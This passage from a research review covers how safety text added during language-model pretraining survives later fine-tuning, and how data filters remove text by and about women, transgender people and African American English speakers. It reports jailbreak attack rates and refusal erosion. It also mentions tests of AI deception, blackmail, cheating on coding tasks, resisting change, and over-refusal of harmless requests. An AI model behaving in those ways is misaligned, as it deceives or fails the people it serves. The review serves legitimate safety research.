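The lasting effect was a general readiness to refuse. On one set of requests that mostly sound harmful but aren't, the safety-text copy also kept about 13 points more of its refusals than the web-text copy. A classifier's harmfulness ratings of the replies differed at most weakly between the two copies. The safety text also lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 0.9 points. So Lu and colleagues have good evidence that the last pretraining text can change how a model responds to later training,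 but not that the resulting assistant does less harm.

### Content, order and dose

The copy trained on DCLM, which is better-filtered web text, lost about as much refusal as the one trained on ordinary educational pages, and mathematical text gave no protection either. Writing about how AI systems should behave helped a little on two sets of requests and made things worse on the third. This writing contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text, so the copy trained on safety text probably wasn't just repeating phrases it had read.

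The result for the machine-written lessons is harder to explain. They aren't about safety, but after DPO the copy trained on them refused about as often as the safety-text copy, with no statistically significant difference. Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training three times for each copy but seem to have trained each copy on its last 500 million tokens only once, so some of the differences between sources could be due to chance.

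To test whether order matters, the team trained two more copies of the model on both the DCLM text and the safety text, in opposite orders. Erosion averaged 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 when it came first. Another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to cancel the protection.

The effect also depended on how large a share of training the safety text made up. The team added the same 500 million tokens to later versions of the model, which had already read far more:

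| Tokens read before the addition | Size of the addition, relative to those tokens | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.0% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.1% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than 8.2 because this comparison kept some test requests that overlap with the safety text. The second is very uncertain because it varied by several points between repeats. But when the team added only 5 million tokens to the early version, the protection almost vanished there too. The share therefore seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

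### When to start adding safety text

Lu and colleagues changed only a short stretch at the end of training. Sam and colleagues tested when a developer should start making much larger additions. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. The additions came from *Safety Pretraining* and included rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags. One model received them from the beginning, one after 20% of training, one after 60%, and one never. Until the additions began, each model trained only on text rated safe.

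All four models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples, followed by one pass over harmless school mathematics problems. Which model did best afterwards depended on whether the team generated replies with ordinary sampling or with SafeBeam, the search that uses the warning tags to discard risky drafts.

| Stage or attack | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
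|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After instruction tuning | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After the mathematics problems | After 20% | From the beginning |
| Prompts with text tuned to prevent a refusal | No clear difference | After 20% or 60% |

The differences in attack success were clearest after training on the mathematics problems. SafeBeam relies on the warning tag, so it makes sense that more practice with the tag helps. A simple classifier also separated safe from unsafe text most easily using the activations of the model that had seen tags from the start. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that, for ordinary sampling, a model benefits from learning about language and the world first.

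An early start didn't make the models refuse more under ordinary sampling. On everyday harmless requests, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often than the others. The earliest start also gave the highest average accuracy on seven benchmarks, at 37.2%, compared with 35.6% to 36.7% for the rest.

The main weakness is that timing and amount changed together. A model that gets the safety materials from 20% of the way through training is trained on them for the remaining 80%, while one that gets them from 60% is trained on them for only 40%. The team argues that the amount can't be the whole explanation, because more of this text didn't always make a model safer. But the results would look the same if a moderate amount worked best regardless of timing. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens would settle this.

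In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the safety-pretrained model that Maini and colleagues had released with an ordinary model of the same size. They gave both models the same post-training, then trained each for one pass over the mathematics problems. Attack success rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for the safety-pretrained model and from 2.6% to 14.2% for the ordinary one.

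The safety-pretrained model was also far less capable. It averaged 27.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the other model, and was close to guessing on two of them. In their own comparison, Maini and colleagues found that the safety materials barely reduced accuracy, so the two models probably differ in other ways, such as how long they were trained. Those differences could also explain some of the gap in attack success.

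Safety that comes only from post-training doesn't always wear off so quickly. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much of a safety gain is left after a second round of training for helpfulness:

persistence = (*S*both − *S*help) / (*S*safe − *S*help).

Here *S*<sub>both</sub> is the safety score after both rounds, *S*<sub>help</sub> the score after helpfulness training alone and *S*<sub>safe</sub> the score after safety training alone. A value of 1 means the whole gain survives. Most of the gain survived in every model tested. Changing the corpus is therefore most useful where later training would otherwise remove the safety gains, and whether it would has to be tested case by case.

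### Comments from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares early and late additions more directly. It adds first-person comments, based on a set of written principles, to about a tenth of the documents. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both stages. The two comparison models were an ordinary one and one trained with harmful pages filtered out. All five then had the same instruction tuning.

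The team measured values with two tests. In one, the model had to pick which of four actions fit the principles, without being shown the principles. The other used two-option dilemmas that weren't part of training, where at least one option was risky (e.g. deceiving someone or seeking power). Eight further tests measured resistance to attacks.

Adding comments early improved the models' values. The model trained on them throughout pretraining chose the action that fits the principles 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model, and it also made fewer risky choices in the dilemmas. Adding comments only in midtraining barely changed either score, but it improved resistance to attacks at least as much as including them from the start.

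The model with early comments extended its lead on values during post-training. Before post-training, it led the ordinary model by 2.8 points on each of the two tests. Afterwards, it led by 11.5 points on the principles and 18.2 on the dilemmas. The team asked the questions somewhat differently at the two stages, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The team's explanation is that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character who wrote the comments. To make this connection, the team had the language model that wrote the comments also write the answers in the instruction-tuning examples, following the same principles and again including first-person reflections. When the team used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the advantage on the dilemmas mostly disappeared. For the model trained on comments in both stages, the average attack success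 rate was 39% with the original answers and 12% with the answers written to match the comments. A company that controls the whole training process can write matching examples, but someone who downloads the base model and trains it on ordinary conversations would lose much of the benefit.

### Which gains last

The team then varied the share of safety examples in the instruction tuning from 0% to 60%, keeping the total at 300,000 examples. The models with early comments scored higher on both tests of values at every share, and the safety examples hardly changed those scores. Resistance to attacks depended much more on the share of safety examples, improving sharply once there were any and levelling off at about 5%.

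In a second test, meant to resemble someone adapting a finished model, the team trained each assistant on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models' values got worse, but those with early comments still did better than the others. The models also became much less resistant to attacks. The success rate for plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and comments from the start gave no clear protection.

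Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%. This is an easy remedy for a company that adapts a model in good faith, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

Even the lasting gains in values were uneven. The ordinary model made the fewest risky choices on dilemmas about whether an AI should resist people's attempts to change it. The developers also measured values by which option the model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

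### Why early and late additions can both work

The three studies seem to give different advice, but they added different text and measured different things:

| Text added | What the test measured | Placement that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful scenarios with critiques | Refusals left after DPO | At the very end |
| Rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning | After 20% with ordinary sampling, from the start with SafeBeam |
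| Comments based on principles | Choices in new situations | From the first token |
| Comments based on principles | Resistance to attacks | Midtraining is enough |

Refusing is a simple response that a model can learn from recent examples. Applying a principle to an unfamiliar dilemma, or recognising every kind of harmful text, probably takes practice in many contexts, and pretraining offers far more of them. If this is right, late text strengthens refusals, while early text shapes what the model treats as important or dangerous. The findings on warning tags and both results for the comments fit this explanation, but it is still an interpretation because no study has tried all three kinds of text at the same set of times.

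"Early" and "late" also mean different things in these studies. When Lu and colleagues put safety text first, it came only 500 million tokens before the end of pretraining, which most developers would call late. Sam and colleagues' latest start left 240 billion tokens of training with the safety materials, so they did not test using the materials only briefly at the end.

A study of forgetting suggests that developers should use both. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text, then on text about music, and finally on chemistry. Mixing some of the music text into the first stage made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text after the second stage. But after the chemistry training, the models trained on music text early had forgotten less of it. As in Lu and colleagues'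 experiment, a test straight after post-training would not have shown this difference.

Feng and colleagues then trained each model on the music text only once in total. Moving more of that text into pretraining worsened the result after the second stage but improved the result after the chemistry training. The best compromise was to split the text between the two stages. The study measured loss rather than safety, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a consistent result. Its model trained on comments in both stages had good values and resisted attacks well, although it also saw every comment twice.

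### From small models to large ones

All these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters. Experiments at this scale can show that an effect exists and which controls a larger test needs, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect is.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a model the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining* about well-behaved AI, trained another on a similar amount about misaligned AI, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, largely by rewarding correct answers, with no safety training.

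On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On seven conversation-based tests, including tests of deception and blackmail, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the untouched copy or better, with no consistent difference between the two. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, all three copies averaged about the same.

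One possible reason is that too little text was added. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, protection nearly vanished when the added text was about 0.01% of what the model had already been trained on. By that standard, 340 million tokens would be too few for any model already trained on more than 3.4 trillion, as a commercial model of this size may well have been. OpenAI also mentions this possibility, and says that the effects might last longer if the text were added earlier in training.

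Another possible reason is that nothing in the later training built on the documents. Anthropic has tested a method called model spec midtraining, in which a model is trained on documents about its intended behaviour and then on examples of that behaviour. Using both steps reduced misaligned actions in agent tasks more than using the examples alone, at every dataset size from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents totalled only 41 million tokens. A late addition can therefore affect behaviour in realistic tasks if post-training teaches the same thing, much as the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* needed matching examples.

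Small experiments can also miss effects that appear at larger scales. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that adding comments from the start of training reduced risky choices by only about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but by 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. This is encouraging, but two sizes don't establish a trend, and the paper says the effect at the scale of leading models is unknown.

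The comments made up about the same share of the corpus at both sizes, while the share of safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment shrank as the model trained on more text. If the effect depends on the share, large models need a great deal of extra text. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be 150 billion tokens, nearly 700 times the amount of distinct safety text that Lu and colleagues had, and a language model would have to write most of it.

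Shang and colleagues tried to avoid repeating this work for every model. An ordinary "student" model writes replies, and the small safety-pretrained model guides it with its own probabilities for each next token. After training on the mathematics problems, attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time against a guided student with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 14.2% after ordinary safety training. The guided student's accuracy didn't suffer. For Llama 3 8B, which belongs to a different family and is almost five times as large, the rates were 11.9% with guidance and 16.7% with ordinary safety training.

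The students inherited only part of the teacher's resistance. When the team replaced a fifth or more of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did no better than a model with ordinary safety training, while the safety-pretrained teacher remained much safer.

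## Whose writing do the filters remove?

Filters meant to remove harmful text also remove harmless text, and they affect some groups more than others. Word lists and toxicity scores tend to remove more text about women and gay people, and more text in African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans use. Quality classifiers favour text that reads like journalism or an encyclopedia. There is some evidence that this filtering makes models worse at handling the kinds of text it removes, though most of that evidence comes from small, older models.

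### How a filter catches harmless text

A word-list filter removes pages that contain a listed word, regardless of how they use it. C4's list includes "sex", which appears in pornography but also in medical advice and court rulings. It also includes slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents that the list removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics, and some of the removed pages discussed same-sex marriage.

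The team also estimated each document's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The program's labels are rough. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers checked documents that the same program had labelled African American English and found recognisable features of it in fewer than half. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, not for everything that Black Americans write.

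Toxicity classifiers make a different mistake, which Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace to the labelled comments used for training. Raters who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many abusive comments also attack minorities, so the names of minorities appear unusually often in the toxic examples. Suppose that 10% of the comments are toxic, and that the word "gay" appears in 5% of the toxic ones and 1% of the rest. The share of comments containing the word that are toxic is then

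(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 36%.

Most comments containing the word are harmless, but its presence raises the probability of toxicity from 10% to 36%, so a classifier will learn to treat it as evidence that a comment is toxic.

Quality classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles their reference texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description. It compares a page's words with those of Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched the schools to census data. Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated or more urban areas.

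Each of these effects is small, but they add up. By the team's fitted formula, articles from a school in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 percentage points higher than articles from a school in a fully rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The score was also a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

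### Seven filters compared

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and sorts their methods for filtering out harmful text into eight types. These range from word lists and address blocklists to company safety policies that the reports barely describe. Recent reports tend to disclose less than those from a few years ago.

They then tested seven filters on five samples from an August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. A program found the names of people and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed:

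| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
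| Quality classifier based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters which reduce harmful text also make vulnerable groups rarer in the data. The table supports this for women, who lost the most under all five filters aimed at harm. The support is not consistent for post-colonial people, because C4's word list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men.

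The effect on the overall mix is also slight. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, according to the table, 21.2% after C4's word list. The stricter quality classifier would raise their share to 24.7%, because it removed a larger share of men's mentions than of women's. The filters are also meant to remove some of this text. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the top five before filtering.

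The quality classifiers did little to remove harmful text. The stricter one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the sentences the other filters had flagged, so flagged text made up a larger share of what remained. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that a quality filter didn't make a model's output less toxic.

Wikidata mostly covers well-known people. A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also looked at words for genders and nationalities. The team took sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged and counted how many each filter had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about people who aren't transgender. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. Of the other three filters, Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people less often, and the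 other two showed little difference. Because the sample contained only flagged sentences, these figures don't show how much of all text about transgender people the list would remove.

Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. One such sentence, flagged by Dolma's classifier, described how a doctor examines a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on, so the filters may do better on an ordinary sample.

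### Whose websites and dialects

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied how filters treat text by different groups of people, rather than text about them. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. The quality classifiers selected mostly by topic, and therefore also by occupation. With a classifier based on pages linked from Reddit, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages would keep 43% of game developers' pages, while removing only the lowest-scoring tenth would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages.

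One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from northern Europe, although the team had already selected pages that were probably in English. Some of these pages also had passages in another language, and others contained unfamiliar names. Unexpectedly, the filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', and a country's wealth made no significant difference.

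Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to mainstream English. They also searched 12 corpora and found the dialect scarce even in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, where about one document in 550 was in African American English. In FineWeb-Edu, it was about one in 110,000.

### Does loss in the data become loss in the model?

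The most direct evidence comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after deleting documents above one of three toxicity thresholds, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents. They then compared these models' loss on several kinds of text with that of a model trained on all of C4.

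Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text, but it did so more for sentences about female actors than male ones, and more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans. The ordinary model had predicted the sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), so filtering created that gap. Filtering also widened an existing gap between dialects. The ordinary model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, so its perplexity was about twice as high on the tweets in African American English.

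The comparison doesn't include a model trained on an equally small random sample of C4. Training on less text might by itself hurt a model more on rare dialects than on common ones, which could explain part of that result. It less convincingly explains the gap between male and female actors.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made the existing model GPT-2 less toxic. One of their methods, which steers the model's activations as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. None of their four methods filters the pretraining text, so this is evidence about the biased labels that the methods share with toxicity filters, not about the effect of deleting text.

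Loss can also understate the damage. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that screen a model's output. If such a filter accepts any given text of *n* tokens with a probability of at least *ε*, it can't raise the loss per token by more than

−ln(*ε*) / *n*.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the texts a model generates about women, and each text is 200 tokens long. Users would almost never see a text about women, but the measured loss on those texts would rise by at most 0.023, an easy change to overlook. A filter on the training corpus works differently, but a small change in average loss is weak reassurance there too.

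Recent models still have trouble with dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave several families of models, including GPT-5.5, the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, and all did worse in African American English. Corpus filters can't be the whole cause, because Yang also found differences in how tokenizers split the two dialects and in the reward models used for post-training.

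One of these experiments suggests why missing text might matter. Yang calculated how training on a document would change a model's parameters, and found that the changes were less alike for the same problem in two dialects than for two unrelated documents in standard English. So a model may not learn to handle a dialect just by reading the same content in standard English. But no one in these studies gave filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training, so it's unclear how much of the difference between them would remain in a finished assistant.

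### What could developers do instead?

A limit on the proportion of listed words, like ELMOD's, allows more of them on long pages than on short ones. In Deas and colleagues' web sample, pages in African American English were about a third shorter than those in mainstream English, so fewer listed words would put them over the limit.

Developers could also give more weight to what survives, as OpenAI did after filtering images for DALL·E 2. C4's word list kept 58% of documents classed as African American English and 93.8% of those classed as White-aligned. Counting each surviving document in the first group

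0.938 / 0.58 = 1.6

times would restore the original balance between them. But this would only repeat the documents that the list had spared, and they aren't typical. Deas and colleagues found that sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were among the most common features of the dialect in C4 before the word list was applied, and far less prominent afterwards. The original balance was also poor. Without the word list, only about 0.11% of C4's documents are in African American English, compared with 0.07% with it.

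A classifier that reads whole sentences should be able to tell a slur from a discussion of one, but only if it learned from good labels. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, which are language models with 8 billion parameters each that check an assistant's inputs and outputs. Though far more sophisticated than a word list, they flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about others. The two students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

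Better training may help. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, compares ways to make a classifier fairer across six varieties of English. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so mistakes on a rare dialect hardly count. One alternative divides the examples into 12 groups, one for each combination of dialect and toxicity label, and minimises the error of the worst group:

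max *L*(*g*) over all groups *g*.

This approach needs some labelled examples from every group. The paper describes collecting a fully balanced set as practically infeasible for marginalised dialects, so it also tests sampling the groups more evenly during training.

The easiest step is for developers to run a filter on samples of text by and about different groups and publish the pass rates before deleting anything. Stranisci and colleagues want word lists to come with such figures. Pass rates show where a developer needs to change the filter or look for more sources. Gururangan and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting text from people whom the usual sources leave out. For African American English, that could mean collecting transcripts of conversations. These are scarce online, but most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested scored them higher than song lyrics and tweets.

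### The case for accepting some loss

More text about a group doesn't always represent it better. Native speakers working with Deas and colleagues judged 28.9% of the African American English texts left in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and judged that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both shares were higher without the word list, so the list does remove some harmful caricatures. About half of the remaining texts didn't seem to come from native speakers, and some were company advertisements imitating the dialect. But the judges agreed very little on what counted as a stereotype, so these figures are rough.

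Rewriting toxic text in a milder form may reduce a model's preference for stereotypes less than deleting the text does. When Trhlik and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences in their small corpus, the trained model's preference for stereotypes fell only slightly, and much less than after deletion. They suspect that the rewriting introduced some of Llama's biases.

People whose writing a filter removes can also benefit from it. Welbl and colleagues had their models continue tweets in African American English and White-aligned English, then asked people to rate the toxicity of the continuations. With the strictest filter, the average rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some writers would prefer that nobody trained on their work.

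These are good reasons to tolerate mistakes in a filter that removes a lot of abuse, but they give little support to C4's word list, because Longpre and colleagues' toxicity classifier worked nearly as well and deleted less text.
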